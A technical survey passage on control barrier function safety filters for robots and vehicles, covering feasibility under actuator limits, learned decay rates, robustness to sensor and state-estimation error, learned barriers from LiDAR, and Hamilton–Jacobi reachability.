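*Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test of whether a filter with one barrier has a solution at the current instant. It assumes the allowed inputs form a polytope, a region with flat sides and corners. The barrier condition is linear in the input, so some allowed input satisfies it if and only if at least one corner does. For the car, the corners are full braking and full throttle, and the test only has to check full braking. If some allowed input can keep h from falling, the filter has a solution for any class-K function. The choice of function therefore affects whether a solution exists only when every allowed input makes h fall.

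From this analysis, Zeng and colleagues conclude that too low a decay rate can cause infeasibility, whereas the car fails when its rate is too high. Both results hold because they concern different moments. In any state where the rate is above v/d, raising it further loosens the car's constraint. But a high rate earlier in the trip allowed the car to get so close while still moving fast.

### Conflicts between obstacles

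Two obstacles can make the filter infeasible even if the actuators are unlimited. Suppose a robot moves along a line between two walls 2 m apart. It is midway between them, heading for the wall in front at 2 m/s, and its input u is its acceleration in that direction. The decay rates are 3 per second for the wall in front and 0.5 for the wall behind. The two constraints are

- u ≤ 9 × 1 − 6 × 2 = −3, for the wall in front
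- u ≥ −0.25 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −2.25, for the wall behind.

The robot must brake at 3 m/s² or more for the wall ahead and at 2.25 m/s² or less for the wall behind. Both barriers satisfy their starting conditions, so each would be safe on its own. The situation is not dangerous either, since braking at 3 m/s² would stop the robot after 0.67 m. The wall behind restricts braking because its low rate lets the robot's speed away from it fall only gradually. With a rate of 3 for both walls, the constraint for the wall behind would be u ≥ −21, and the conflict would disappear.

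In their test with two obstacles, Ma and colleagues ran the alpha-net separately for each one, so their method doesn't rule out a pair of rates whose constraints conflict. The corner test doesn't detect the conflict either, because a different input may satisfy each constraint. With several obstacles, a program has to check that a single input satisfies all the constraints.

### Slack and relaxed limits

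Infeasibility is also a problem in training, because a program without a solution has no gradient. Ma and colleagues avoid this with a slack variable δ. They loosen the barrier condition by δ² and add ζδ² to the filter's objective, where ζ is a fixed positive weight. For the car, a short calculation shows that the filter then never brakes harder than ζ/2 when the nominal command is zero, because beyond that point more slack adds less to the objective than more braking. During training, slack therefore acts like a limit on the brakes, except that the filter violates the barrier condition instead of becoming infeasible.

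Removing the slack at test time restores the hard condition, so the safety theorem applies again, but the filter may again have no solution. The penalty on slack discourages rates that require slack in the training environments, but it does not account for weaker brakes or pairs of obstacles that never occurred there.

Another approach is to relax the actuator limits instead of the barrier condition. In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a BarrierNet to imitate a controller whose commands strictly satisfied both the safety constraints and the actuator limits. They relaxed or removed the limits during training and restored them afterwards. Because the example commands are within the limits, the program should still have a solution once the limits are restored, provided the network has learned to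 reproduce those commands. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an input the network has never seen can still make the program infeasible, and such inputs are the main concern in a new environment. They suggest adding another CBF that keeps the state and the decay rates within a region where a solution is known to exist.

Parwana and Panagou describe an earlier method that learns such a region from simulations. It samples many parameter settings, simulates each one, and labels it by whether the filter stayed feasible. A classifier fitted to these labels then supplies an extra barrier condition, so the result can be no more reliable than the classifier.

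### Optimal-decay filters

A filter can also loosen its own constraint when it needs to. The optimal-decay filter of Zeng and colleagues treats the decay rate as a second unknown and solves

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² + ½w(ω − ω₀)² over u and ω, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −ωα(h(x)) and the actuator limits.

Here ω scales the class-K function, ω₀ is its preferred value, and the weight w sets the penalty for departing from it. Strictly inside the safe set, α(h) is positive, so a large enough ω makes the condition hold for any input. Zeng and colleagues therefore prove that the program has a solution at every such state.

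On the edge, however, α(h) is zero, so ω has no effect. If no allowed input can keep h from falling there, the machine leaves the safe set. This can happen even if the filter is feasible inside the set, because the filter can keep raising ω while the machine approaches the edge too fast to stop.

For the car on the dry road, the demand at p = 3 reaches the 5 m/s² limit at 2.35 m and 4.4 m/s. Raising both rates to 3.5 at that point cuts the demand to 1.7 m/s², but the demand then climbs again and peaks at 5.7 m/s², above the 5.5 m/s² that the original rates would have required. Raising the rates postponed the conflict and made it slightly worse. Parwana and Panagou similarly criticize methods that relax the constraint only when needed, because they do not guarantee persistent feasibility with several barriers and limited inputs.

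Ong and colleagues prove what the 2021 paper left open, namely that the filter also has a solution on the edge of the safe set, that its command changes smoothly enough for the theorem to apply, and that the set is forward invariant. The designer has to check only that h increases without any input at points where h is zero and the input has no effect on ḣ. However, this test assumes unlimited inputs. Zeng and colleagues allow for actuator limits but prove nothing at the edge.

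The newer result does solve a problem that ordinary high-order CBFs cannot. A fast robot at the centre of a disc of radius R violates the usual constraint, because its acceleration has no effect on the constraint there. An optimal-decay filter can satisfy its condition at that point by raising ω, because the second function in the chain, ν₁ = ḣ + p₁h, equals p₁R² there, which is well above zero.

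### Input-constrained barriers

Input-constrained CBFs take the actuator limits into account when the designer constructs the barrier. As Kim and colleagues set out the definition, the chain of functions is

- b₀ = h
- bᵢ = min ḃᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ(bᵢ₋₁), for each link before the last,

where the minimum is over all allowed inputs. Each of these links therefore assumes the worst input that the actuators can deliver. The inner safe set contains the states where all these functions are at least zero. The function h is an input-constrained CBF if, at every state in the inner safe set, some allowed input satisfies the final condition. That rules out infeasibility anywhere in the set, and since the machine never leaves the set, the filter is recursively feasible.

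For the car, ḣ = −v does not depend on the input, so b₁ = pd − v, as in the ordinary chain. On the edge of the inner safe set, v = pd and the final condition requires braking at pv. The requirement for every state at speeds up to v is therefore

p ≤ b/v.

This allows a rate of 1 per second on the dry road and 0.4 on the slippery one. The earlier limits of 2.7 and 1.1 were higher by a factor of e because they covered only a car arriving from far away. At the new rates, the filter starts braking at 10 m and 25 m, so the stronger guarantee adds a good deal of travel time.

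If no suitable rate exists, a designer can add more links, which shrinks the inner safe set. Finding a valid combination is difficult in general. *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* notes that checking a combination requires searching the whole inner safe set. It compares finding a valid one to finding a Lyapunov function, which proves stability and also has no general method of construction.

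### Online Adaptive CBF

Online Adaptive CBF, by Kim and colleagues, searches for a rate that will work for the next stretch of the trip and repeats the search as the robot moves, so no single rate has to be valid everywhere.

Kim and colleagues use a network that takes a candidate for that rate as an input and predicts how well it would work. The controller can then compare many candidates and reject those whose predictions may be unreliable. The alpha-net and BarrierNet instead predict the rate directly. Kim and colleagues object that this requires the controller to treat the network's output as always correct. A network can be confidently wrong about situations rare in its training data, and a wrong rate immediately changes which commands the filter accepts.

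A candidate is locally validated over the next T seconds if the current state lies in the candidate's inner safe set and the predicted motion, with the rate held fixed, satisfies the barrier condition throughout. The controller updates the rate more often than every T seconds, so each validation covers the whole period in which the rate is in use.

The condition on the current state is essential. An example in *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, an earlier version of the work, apparently unintentionally shows why. An object at position −1 moves at −2 per time step towards a wall at −2. The paper classifies the rates 0.1 and 0.1 as locally valid because some allowed input satisfies the final condition. But whatever the input, the object's next position is −3, which is beyond the wall. The final condition is meaningless here because the object is already outside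 the inner safe set.

Checking this condition at every update also prevents the collision that can occur when a controller lowers its rates during the motion. But validation over a finite horizon does not by itself guarantee recursive feasibility. For the car on the slippery road with p = 3 and a one-second horizon, the prediction shows no problem until the car is about 8.1 m from the wall, but no pair of equal rates works below 8.4 m. The controller would therefore detect the problem just after losing its last workable pair. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk in training by simulating each run for long enough to reach the goal, which lies in a region where the robot can remain safely, so the network's predictions reflect the whole trip. Even so, a valid candidate is not guaranteed to exist at the next update, and the published algorithm has no fallback if none does.

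### How it predicts and checks risk

To produce training data, Kim and colleagues simulate runs with random starting states, obstacles and candidate rates. For each run, they record how long the robot makes too little progress towards the goal, and a risk score based on the largest value of λ₁exp(−λ₂b_r) during the run. Here b_r is the value of the final barrier condition, and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. The exponential is at most 1 exactly when b_r is at least zero, so a score no higher than λ₁ means that the robot never violated the condition. Runs that end in a collision or an infeasible program get a large penalty.

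The earlier version divided this quantity by a term that grows with the distance to the obstacle, so a violation far from an obstacle could receive a low score. The revised score is the larger of the divided and undivided values.

Three networks, trained from different random starting weights, each predict a bell curve for the risk score. A candidate then has to pass two checks:

- *Disagreement between the networks.* If their predictions differ too much, the controller discards the candidate as unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using 200,000 further simulated trajectories per system, so that at least 95% of trajectories from the training distribution should pass at every step. This limits how often the check rejects familiar situations, but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones.
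- *Predicted risk.* For each network, the average of the worst 5% of its predicted scores must be no higher than λ₁. For a bell curve, this average is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations.

The controller picks the candidate with the best predicted progress among those that pass. All the candidates lie near the previous rate, and a graphics processor can evaluate them in parallel.

### Results on five systems

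Kim and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of four simulated systems with limited inputs: a wheeled robot, a quadrotor in a vertical plane, a quadrotor in three dimensions, and a car-like robot among moving obstacles. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed, followed by the average time of the runs that reached the goal. A run failed if there was a collision or the filter had no solution, and the paper does not report the two separately.

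| Controller | Wheeled robot | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Car-like robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low rates | 0%, 31.1 s | 1%, 29.2 s | 0%, 24.6 s | 0%, 19.9 s |
| Fixed high rates | 39%, 10.3 s | 4%, 11.6 s | 21%, 12.5 s | 84%, 4.2 s |
| Optimal decay, quadratic program | 39%, 32.3 s | 9%, none arrived | not tested | 21%, 5.2 s |
| Optimal decay, with planning | 0%, 29.2 s | 4%, 28.6 s | 0%, 22.7 s | not tested |
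| BarrierNet | 60%, 8.1 s | 29%, none arrived | not tested | 75%, 4.0 s |
| Online Adaptive CBF, nearest obstacle only | 11%, 23.9 s | 11%, 16.2 s | 2%, 17.0 s | 2%, 8.6 s |
| Online Adaptive CBF, all detected obstacles | 0%, 10.8 s | 0%, 16.8 s | 0%, 15.1 s | 1%, 9.8 s |

The full method had one failure in 400 runs and took roughly a third to two thirds as long as the fixed low rates. The test environments included numbers and arrangements of obstacles outside the training distribution. Even 100 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

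On the first three systems, the comparison with BarrierNet and the optimal-decay quadratic program is uneven because Online Adaptive CBF uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, whereas the other two solve for one instant at a time. Adding planning to the optimal-decay method was enough to cut its failures on the wheeled robot from 39% to 0%. Compared with that version, the main benefit of Online Adaptive CBF is speed, with trips of 10.8 seconds instead of 29.2.

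The car-like robot is a fairer test of safety because every controller tested on it uses a quadratic program. Online Adaptive CBF failed in 1% of runs, compared with 21% for optimal decay and 75% for BarrierNet. It was also slower than both, although their averages leave out failed runs.

Kim and colleagues trained BarrierNet with slack and without hard input limits, using only successful runs, then imposed the limits at test time. Its high failure rates suggest that imitating feasible examples does not reliably keep the filter feasible. But they used their own implementation of BarrierNet, which receives information about only the five nearest obstacles.

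The last two rows of the table show the benefit of using information about the surroundings. In the full method, a graph neural network combines information about every obstacle in range, while the simpler version uses only the nearest. On the wheeled robot, the simpler version failed in 11% of runs and took more than twice as long as the full method. A rate that suits the nearest obstacle may not leave the robot enough braking to avoid the next one.

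The fifth system is an aircraft that takes off and lands vertically but cruises like an aeroplane. Kim and colleagues report one scenario, in which it arrives at 20 m/s, passes an obstacle, slows to a hover and lands. With low fixed rates, it climbed over the obstacle and landed in 13.45 seconds. With high fixed rates, the filter became infeasible and the aircraft crashed. The adaptive controller kept the rates low while the aircraft was flying fast and raised them as it slowed. The aircraft passed under the obstacle and landed in 9.95 seconds.

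These results all come from simulations. Kim and colleagues note that the method depends on how well the training data cover the operating conditions and how accurate the model of the machine is. If the tyres grip less than the model assumes, the method can accept a rate that the brakes cannot support.

### How much prediction error the filter can tolerate

Li, Li and Chen (2026), in *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, ask how accurate the risk predictor must be for the filter to remain feasible. They compare the learned controller with an ideal one that knows the true risk of every candidate rate. Let μ be the amount by which the best allowed input satisfies the barrier condition at the ideal controller's rates. The filter has a solution at the learned controller's rates if

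L_Ψ × L_M × ε < the smallest μ in the operating region,

where ε is the largest prediction error, L_M is the most that the chosen rates can change per unit of error, and L_Ψ is the most that the barrier condition can change per unit change in the rates. These limits on sensitivity are Lipschitz constants. The proof simply follows the error through each step.

The chosen rates must therefore vary smoothly with the predictions. Kim and colleagues' selection rule does not ensure this, because a tiny change in predicted risk can push a candidate over the threshold. Li and colleagues replace the rule with a weighted average of all the candidates, giving risky ones very little weight.

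The condition also requires μ to be positive throughout the operating region. This is a demanding assumption, because the ideal choice of rates must always leave the filter some room within the actuator limits. For example, if the ideal controller chose p = 3 for a car 1 m from the wall at 5 m/s, the constraint would require 21 m/s² of braking. The brakes cannot deliver that on either road, so μ would be negative. For this reason, Li and colleagues call their main theorem a robustness result. It shows how much error a controller can tolerate if the ideal version is already safe.

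They calculate that their original predictor would need a safety margin of at least 78.3, in the units of the barrier condition, and that removing harmful training samples lowers this to 47.7. But they don't report the ideal controller's margin, so the experiments don't establish that the condition holds. In a layout with 16 obstacles, the improved controller had no collisions, while the original adaptive controller had three. With a single obstacle, the two performed identically over 20 runs.

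The benefit of removing the samples is also uncertain. The original predictor trained on 1,050 samples, and removing the worst 10% should have left 945, but the improved predictor trained on 661, so something else about the training set must have changed too.

Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, remove the online filter altogether. They train a network to output commands directly, by differentiating through simulated trajectories, and use a barrier condition in the training loss:

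h(x_{k+1}) > (1 − η)h(x_k), with η between 0 and 1.

Because the network doesn't solve an optimization program during operation, the counterpart to infeasibility is that it may output a command that breaks a constraint. Wu and Drgoňa prove that a finite number of training samples can be enough to rule this out with certainty, not just with high probability. In their simulations, violations fell to zero as the number of samples grew.

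The proof assumes that the dynamics, the function h and the learned controller are all Lipschitz continuous on bounded sets. These assumptions make it possible to draw conclusions about states between the samples. If a quantity is at least m at a sample and cannot change by more than L per unit of distance, it remains positive within a distance of m/L of that sample.

They also assume that from every starting state in the safe set, some sequence of allowed commands satisfies the barrier condition throughout. This is false for a car moving at 5 m/s on the slippery road, 5 m from the wall. The designer would first have to shrink the safe set to exclude such states, which requires knowing how well tires grip the road.

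## Obstacles estimated from sensors

A safety filter protects a machine only from obstacles that its barrier function describes. So far, we have assumed that the obstacle's position and the machine's motion are known exactly. A real robot estimates both from cameras, laser scans and wheel sensors, and its estimates are always slightly wrong.

### The margin for a known error

For the car and the wall, with both decay rates equal to p, the filter must use the estimated distance d̂ and closing speed v̂ to enforce u ≤ p²d̂ − 2pv̂. If the sensors overestimate the distance by up to ε and underestimate the speed by up to ε_v, then in the worst case this limit is p²ε + 2pε_v too high, and the car heads for a resting point ε + 2ε_v/p beyond the wall. With errors of 0.3 m and 0.2 m/s and p = 1 per second, that is 0.7 m, so the car hits the wall.

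The remedy is to subtract the largest possible excess:

u ≤ p²d̂ − 2pv̂ − (p²ε + 2pε_v).

Any command that satisfies this also satisfies the true constraint, as long as the errors stay within their bounds. The starting condition also needs a margin, so p must be at least (v̂ + ε_v)/(d̂ − ε). For the car at 4 m and 5 m/s, this raises the smallest valid rate from 1.25 to 1.41 per second. The alpha-net would have to use the higher value as its lower bound.

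The margin makes the car stop farther from the wall. If the errors go the other way, the car stops 2ε + 4ε_v/p short of the wall, which is 1.4 m at p = 1 and 0.87 m at p = 3. An error in speed therefore adds more distance when the rate p is low.

In a plane, the filter also needs to know which direction leads away from the obstacle, and the gradient of h supplies it. Long, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation*, derive a margin for errors in both quantities. Let h̃ be the estimated barrier function, e_h the largest error in its value and e_g the largest error in its gradient. The true value of h is at least h̃ − e_h. The gradient error does the most harm when it points directly against the robot's motion, where it lowers ḣ by e_g times the length of ẋ. Allowing for both worst cases gives

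∇h̃ · (f + gu) − e_g‖f + gu‖ + α(h̃ − e_h) ≥ 0.

The command u now appears inside a norm, so the constraint is no longer linear and the filter changes from a quadratic program to a second-order cone program. The new program is still convex and quick to solve.

For a round obstacle, let h be the distance to its surface. An error in the radius changes only h, while an error in the centre's position also changes the direction of the gradient, especially when the robot is close. If the estimated centre may be off by 0.2 m and the robot is 1 m from it, the gradient can be wrong by about 12 degrees, so e_g is about 0.2. Suppose the obstacle's radius is 0.5 m, the robot controls its velocity directly and p = 1. With exact information, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s and move parallel to the surface at any speed. With the margin, it may approach at up to 0.25 m/s and move parallel to the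 surface at up to 1.5 m/s.

### Driving from camera images

Xiao and colleagues showed how much these errors matter in their 2022 study of a BarrierNet that drives from camera images. They recorded about two hours of real driving in different seasons, weather and light. They then used VISTA, a simulator that generates new camera views from recorded footage, to place the car at new positions on those roads and add other cars as obstacles. A slow predictive controller with access to the true state supplied the example commands. The training set contained about 400,000 images.

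From a front-view image, the network estimates the car's sideways offset from the lane centre d, its heading relative to the road, the distance along the road to the obstacle Δs, and the obstacle's own sideways offset d_obs. The training loss penalises errors in each of these estimates as well as in the final command. The barrier layer then uses the estimates as if they were exact, in

h = Δs² + (d − d_obs)² − r²,

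where r is the radius of a disc that covers the obstacle. Xiao and colleagues measured how often the car crashed in VISTA and how close it came to the obstacle.

| Controller | Crash rate | Minimum clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Network without the barrier layer | 0.53 | 0.43 m |
| With the barrier layer, obstacle estimated from the camera | 0.28 | 0.55 m |
| With the barrier layer, true obstacle information | 0.03 | 0.61 m |

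The first two rows show that the layer nearly halved the crash rate even when its information was poor. The last two rows differ in the information the barrier receives, so perception errors account for roughly nine tenths of the remaining crashes.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.03 arises because the car does not move exactly as the model predicts and because the filter enforces its condition only at each control step. They describe this test as using true obstacle information in one place and an ideal state estimator in another, so the car may still have had to estimate its own offset and heading. Errors in those estimates could also have caused some of the crashes.

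They also sorted the runs by the size of each estimation error. Crashes generally became more frequent as errors grew, and errors in d_obs were the most harmful, because d_obs roughly indicates whether the obstacle is to the left or right of the car. If the obstacle is half a metre to the left and the network places it half a metre to the right, (d − d_obs)² is unchanged, so h is correct, but the sideways part of its gradient has the wrong sign and the filter favours steering towards the obstacle. Enlarging the disc would not correct the direction. A margin large enough to cover this gradient error would restrict almost all forward motion near the obstacle, so bounding the error helps only if perception is already fairly good.

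Xiao and colleagues then tested the trained networks on a full-size Lexus at a rural site covered in snow and ice. For safety, most obstacles were virtual cars inserted into the camera image, and only a few tests used a real parked car. In one of the two avoidance runs they show, both networks passed the obstacle, and the barrier layer left more room. In the other, the reference command would not have avoided the car in front, and the barrier layer corrected it. Barriers for lane keeping also helped the car stay on the road in sharp turns. These tests show that the system can run on a real car, but the team reports no crash rates for them, so the figures in the table come only from simulation.

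### Barriers built from laser scans

A laser range sensor, or LiDAR, measures distance directly, so the barrier is easier to estimate from its data than from a camera's. Long and colleagues build the barrier while the robot drives. For each obstacle, a network learns the signed distance function, which gives the distance to the surface and is negative inside. Each scan supplies points on the surface, where the distance is zero, and points slightly in front of it along the same laser rays, where the distance is a small known number. The training loss fits the network to these distances and pushes the length of its gradient towards 1, its value for any true distance function.

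A network that trains only on the latest scan gradually forgets the sides of the obstacle scanned earlier. Training on every past scan prevents this but takes longer as scans accumulate. Long and colleagues instead train on the new scan together with points sampled from the surface the network had already learned. Over eight simulated objects, the average surface error was 5.7 cm with new scans alone, 1.8 cm with the sampled points added, and 1.5 cm with all the scans. A smaller network could update in under 0.1 seconds on a graphics processor.

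Long and colleagues then compared two controllers in eight simulated environments that the robot had never mapped. The controller with the error margin reached its goal in all eight, while the one that treated the learned distances as exact failed in three. Where both succeeded, the margin usually made the robot stray further from its planned path. They also mentioned a simpler alternative, enlarging every obstacle by the distance error and ignoring the gradient error, but did not test it, so the separate benefit of the gradient term is unknown.

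The weak point is the error bounds, which Long and colleagues set by comparing the learned surfaces with the true ones. A robot in a new environment cannot make this comparison. They also used average errors, although the proof needs the largest errors, and assumed that both errors shrink to zero at the obstacle's surface. The derivation above does not need this assumption for safety, provided the constraint has a solution. However, if the gradient error reached 1, a velocity-controlled robot that might already be touching the obstacle would have no acceptable command, because it could not determine which direction led away from it.

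Vo builds the barrier directly from LiDAR points. The filter picks a few representative points from the current scan and treats each as a small round obstacle. A network sets the decay rate and the point on the robot from which the filter measures distance. Vo trained the system on human demonstrations with a wheeled Jackal robot and tested it in cluttered laboratory layouts that were not in the training data. The system handled narrow passages and U-shaped layouts better than two controllers with fixed parameters. These tests support adapting the parameters to the scan but do not address measurement error. The constraint has no margin for such error, and the filter also allows slack.

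### Joining local barriers during exploration

A robot that enters an unknown building sees only its immediate surroundings, so any barrier it learns there is valid only locally. Lutkus, Anantharaman and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Composition of Learned Control Barrier Functions in Unknown Environments*, learn a new local barrier hᵢ after each scan and combine them as

H(x) = maxᵢ hᵢ(x).

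The maximum is the right choice because each hᵢ is positive on a region where the robot can stay safe indefinitely, and the robot only needs to be in one of these regions. Chen and colleagues instead approximated a minimum when they merged several obstacles, because a robot must avoid all of them at once.

The maximum works only if every local barrier is negative outside the region where it was learned. Many function families oscillate far from their data, and if even one barrier is wrongly positive somewhere the robot has never seen, H is positive there too. Lutkus and colleagues build each barrier from bumps that fall to exactly zero beyond a fixed radius, then subtract a positive constant. The barrier is therefore negative far from the data, and unexplored space counts as unsafe until a scan covers it.

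The union of the local safe regions is provably forward invariant under three conditions. Each local barrier must be valid in its own region, and every bump with a positive weight must lie far enough inside that region. The filter must also have a solution that satisfies the conditions of all barriers whose values are close to the maximum. If no such solution exists at a crossing between two regions, the robot can stay in its current region and try again later.

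LiDAR shows which positions are free but not which speeds or headings are safe in them. Lutkus and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated car that has a fixed speed and a limited turning rate. Distance to the nearest obstacle does not depend on heading, so steering has no immediate effect on it. As a result, a first-order filter based on distance let the car leave the safe set. To learn a valid barrier, they first computed, for each position in the scan, the headings from which the car could still avoid all space it had not confirmed to be free. The car then explored a walled area with a central obstacle without leaving the safe set. A high-order CBF would also bring steering into the constraint.

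Local barriers were also faster to learn. In a second simulated system, four took 5.2 seconds in total, compared with 14.9 seconds for a single barrier trained on the same data. But the theorem's first condition is hard to check. Lutkus and colleagues found that their learned functions were sometimes too steep to pass the available test of local validity, which is stricter than necessary. The experiments also used an idealised LiDAR and stationary obstacles.

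### Filters for an uncertain state

Other methods assume a bound δ on the error in the estimate of the machine's own state x. The barrier condition is a(x) + b(x)u ≥ 0, where a = ∇h · f + α(h) is the part that the command u cannot change and b = ∇h · g determines the command's effect. An error in x changes both a and b.

Measurement-robust CBFs, an early solution, subtract the most that each part could change within the error bound. This can rule out every command even when a safe one exists. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which h = 1 − x², the estimate is x = 1 and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05.

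| True state | a | b | a + 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.459 | −0.185 | 0.088 |
| 1.00 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.205 |
| 1.05 | −0.103 | 0.215 | 0.328 |

The command u = 2 satisfies the condition at every possible state. A method that combines the worst a with the worst b has to allow for a = −0.103 and b = −0.185 together, although this combination can never occur. It would require a negative u, but the last row requires a positive one, so no command satisfies both.

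Tan and colleagues keep each a with its own b and enforce the condition for every possible pair. They prove that filling in the set of pairs to make it convex rules out no additional commands. If the filled-in set has flat sides, the filter is again a quadratic program. Otherwise, the designer can enclose it in a flat-sided set, which makes the filter somewhat more cautious. The original safe set is then forward invariant, provided the filter has a solution for every estimate and that solution varies smoothly enough.

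Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, take a different route that needs no error bound to compute the command. A controller that receives a wrong state issues a slightly wrong command, so they treat the estimation error as an actuator error and tighten the constraint to

a + bu ≥ γ₁‖b‖ + γ₂‖b‖².

If the command is never off by more than γ₁, the original safe set stays invariant. If it is off by a larger amount D, the machine may leave the set, but only a little. For a linear class-K function with rate p, h stays above −(D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂p). With γ₁ = γ₂ = p = 1 and D = 2, this bound is −0.25. If the input is unlimited, any ordinary CBF can be used in this way.

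Larger constants do not always help, because they also make the command more sensitive to the state, so the same estimation error produces a larger D. They can also keep the machine farther from obstacles than necessary. In one simulation of a robot in a corridor, constants of 2 kept it near the middle when the error was small, instead of letting it follow its winding reference path.

*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* recomputes the two constants at each control step. The program samples 100 states around the current estimate, checks how much the filter's command varies among them, and picks the constants that minimise the possible departure from the safe set. In the hardware test, a tracked robot used a camera and inertial sensors to estimate its position as it drove on a raised concrete platform with two obstacles. With no margin, it fell off the platform and tipped over. With fixed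 constants, it was safe but spent 35.8 seconds away from its reference path, compared with 16.6 seconds for the adaptive version. Another version, whose margin depended only on h, was safe in simulation but violated the safety constraint on the real robot, where the uncertainty changed over time. The theorem assumes a strict error bound, but the robot relied on a 95% confidence region and a finite sample that could miss the worst state.

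*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) identifies a problem with enforcing the condition for every possible state. If a robot heads straight for an obstacle and its sideways position is uncertain, some possible states call for steering left and others right. No single command suits them all, so the robot hesitates. The paper's first filter therefore uses the worst possible a but evaluates b only at the estimated state.

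This leaves the error in b uncovered, so the method adds a check after the filter has chosen a command. If the constraint holds by a margin large enough to cover the largest possible error in bu, the true condition also holds. But when the filter overrides the nominal command, it changes it as little as possible, which leaves no margin. The check can then pass only if the error cannot make the command less effective than estimated, so it mostly certifies commands that the filter did not need to change.

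Their second filter replaces the worst-case calculation with a network that takes the estimate and the error bound and outputs a margin. Rober and colleagues first train the network to copy the first filter's margins, then train it through simulated trajectories with a loss that penalises coming too close to the obstacle, departing from the nominal command and using a large margin. This second filter has no formal guarantee. They tested all these filters on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, using 1,000 runs each. The table shows the results at the higher of the two error levels they report.

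| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs out of time | Time to goal | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Robust CBF, both constants 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Robust CBF, both constants 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Robust CBF, adaptive constants | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Tan and colleagues' filter | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
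| Worst-case a | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The filter of Tan and colleagues was as safe as the learned margin here and only slightly slower to reach the goal, so the learned margin's clearest advantage is that it takes about one eightieth of the computation. The test conditions were also favourable to the learned margin, because the simulated error was a constant offset within a known bound in both training and testing.

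The error was more realistic in tests on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. The robot's odometry understated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and Rober and colleagues added a sideways error of 15 cm. The learned margin avoided both obstacles in all ten trials, while an ordinary CBF collided in three of ten. If the two filters were equally safe, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three collisions happened with the ordinary one, so the trials are encouraging but far from conclusive. The filter also received an error bound that the team had set to cover both the drift and the added error.

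Every such margin tightens the constraint, so a machine with limited actuators is more likely to have no acceptable command. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems together. Like the system on the F-16, its filter predicts where a backup controller would take the machine. It starts the prediction from the estimated state and surrounds the path with an envelope wide enough to contain the true one. The paper proves that keeping the whole envelope safe keeps the machine safe, and that a command within the actuator limits always exists. The result requires exact equations of motion, bounded sensor noise, an estimator with a known error bound, and a backup controller that can hold the machine in a small safe region. The team's separate work on outside disturbances assumes that the controller knows the true state.

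## Learning one barrier for many environments

Most methods described so far keep a known formula for h and learn only its decay rates. A learned barrier replaces the formula with a neural network, so a training error can misplace the edge of the protected region, and no choice of rates can correct that. Researchers take this risk because the obvious formula, the distance to the nearest obstacle, often fails as a barrier.

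### When distance is not a barrier

The car on the slippery road is 5 m from the wall and moving at 5 m/s. It can no longer stop in time, yet h = d is well above zero. The car also passes the high-order chain's test on the starting state, since ν₁ = −5 + 3 × 5 = 10 with both rates at 3 per second. The danger doesn't show up in h or the chain because neither includes the strength of the brakes.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through this example with the limit included. If the brakes can deliver at most b, a car closing at speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. It can avoid the wall exactly when

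V = d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0.

V also works as a barrier function. If the car brakes at a rate a, then V̇ = −v(1 − a/b), which is zero under full braking. Full braking therefore always keeps V from falling, so the barrier condition has a solution for every positive decay rate p. The condition is a ≥ b(1 − pV/v), which never requires more than b while V is at least zero. At 5 m/s on the slippery road, this filter can keep a car safe if it starts 6.25 m from the wall, while the high-order filter with equal rates needed at least 8.4 m.

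### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

For most machines, nobody can write V down by hand. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for computing it. Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin at this moment, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it starts at x and always uses the best allowed commands:

V(x) = max over command sequences of the minimum of ℓ(x(t)) over all future times t.

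If outside disturbances matter, the calculation assumes the worst ones within a stated bound. The states with V ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set. No valid barrier can protect a larger set, because a machine that starts outside the maximal safe set will eventually break the safety requirement.

A computer can find V by starting with V = ℓ and repeatedly applying

V(x) ← min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(next state)}.

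Each pass looks one time step further ahead. At first V is negative only inside the obstacle. It then becomes negative at states from which every command leads into the obstacle, then at states from which every command leads to one of those, until the region stops growing. In continuous time, the result satisfies

min{max over u of ∇V · (f + gu), ℓ − V} = 0.

The left-hand term is never negative, so some allowed command always keeps V from falling, which is more than the barrier condition requires inside the maximal safe set. The other term, ℓ − V, is also never negative, so V never exceeds the current margin.

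Derajić calls V a barrier candidate because its gradient may not exist everywhere. For example, V can have a kink where a robot in front of an obstacle could pass equally well on the left or the right.

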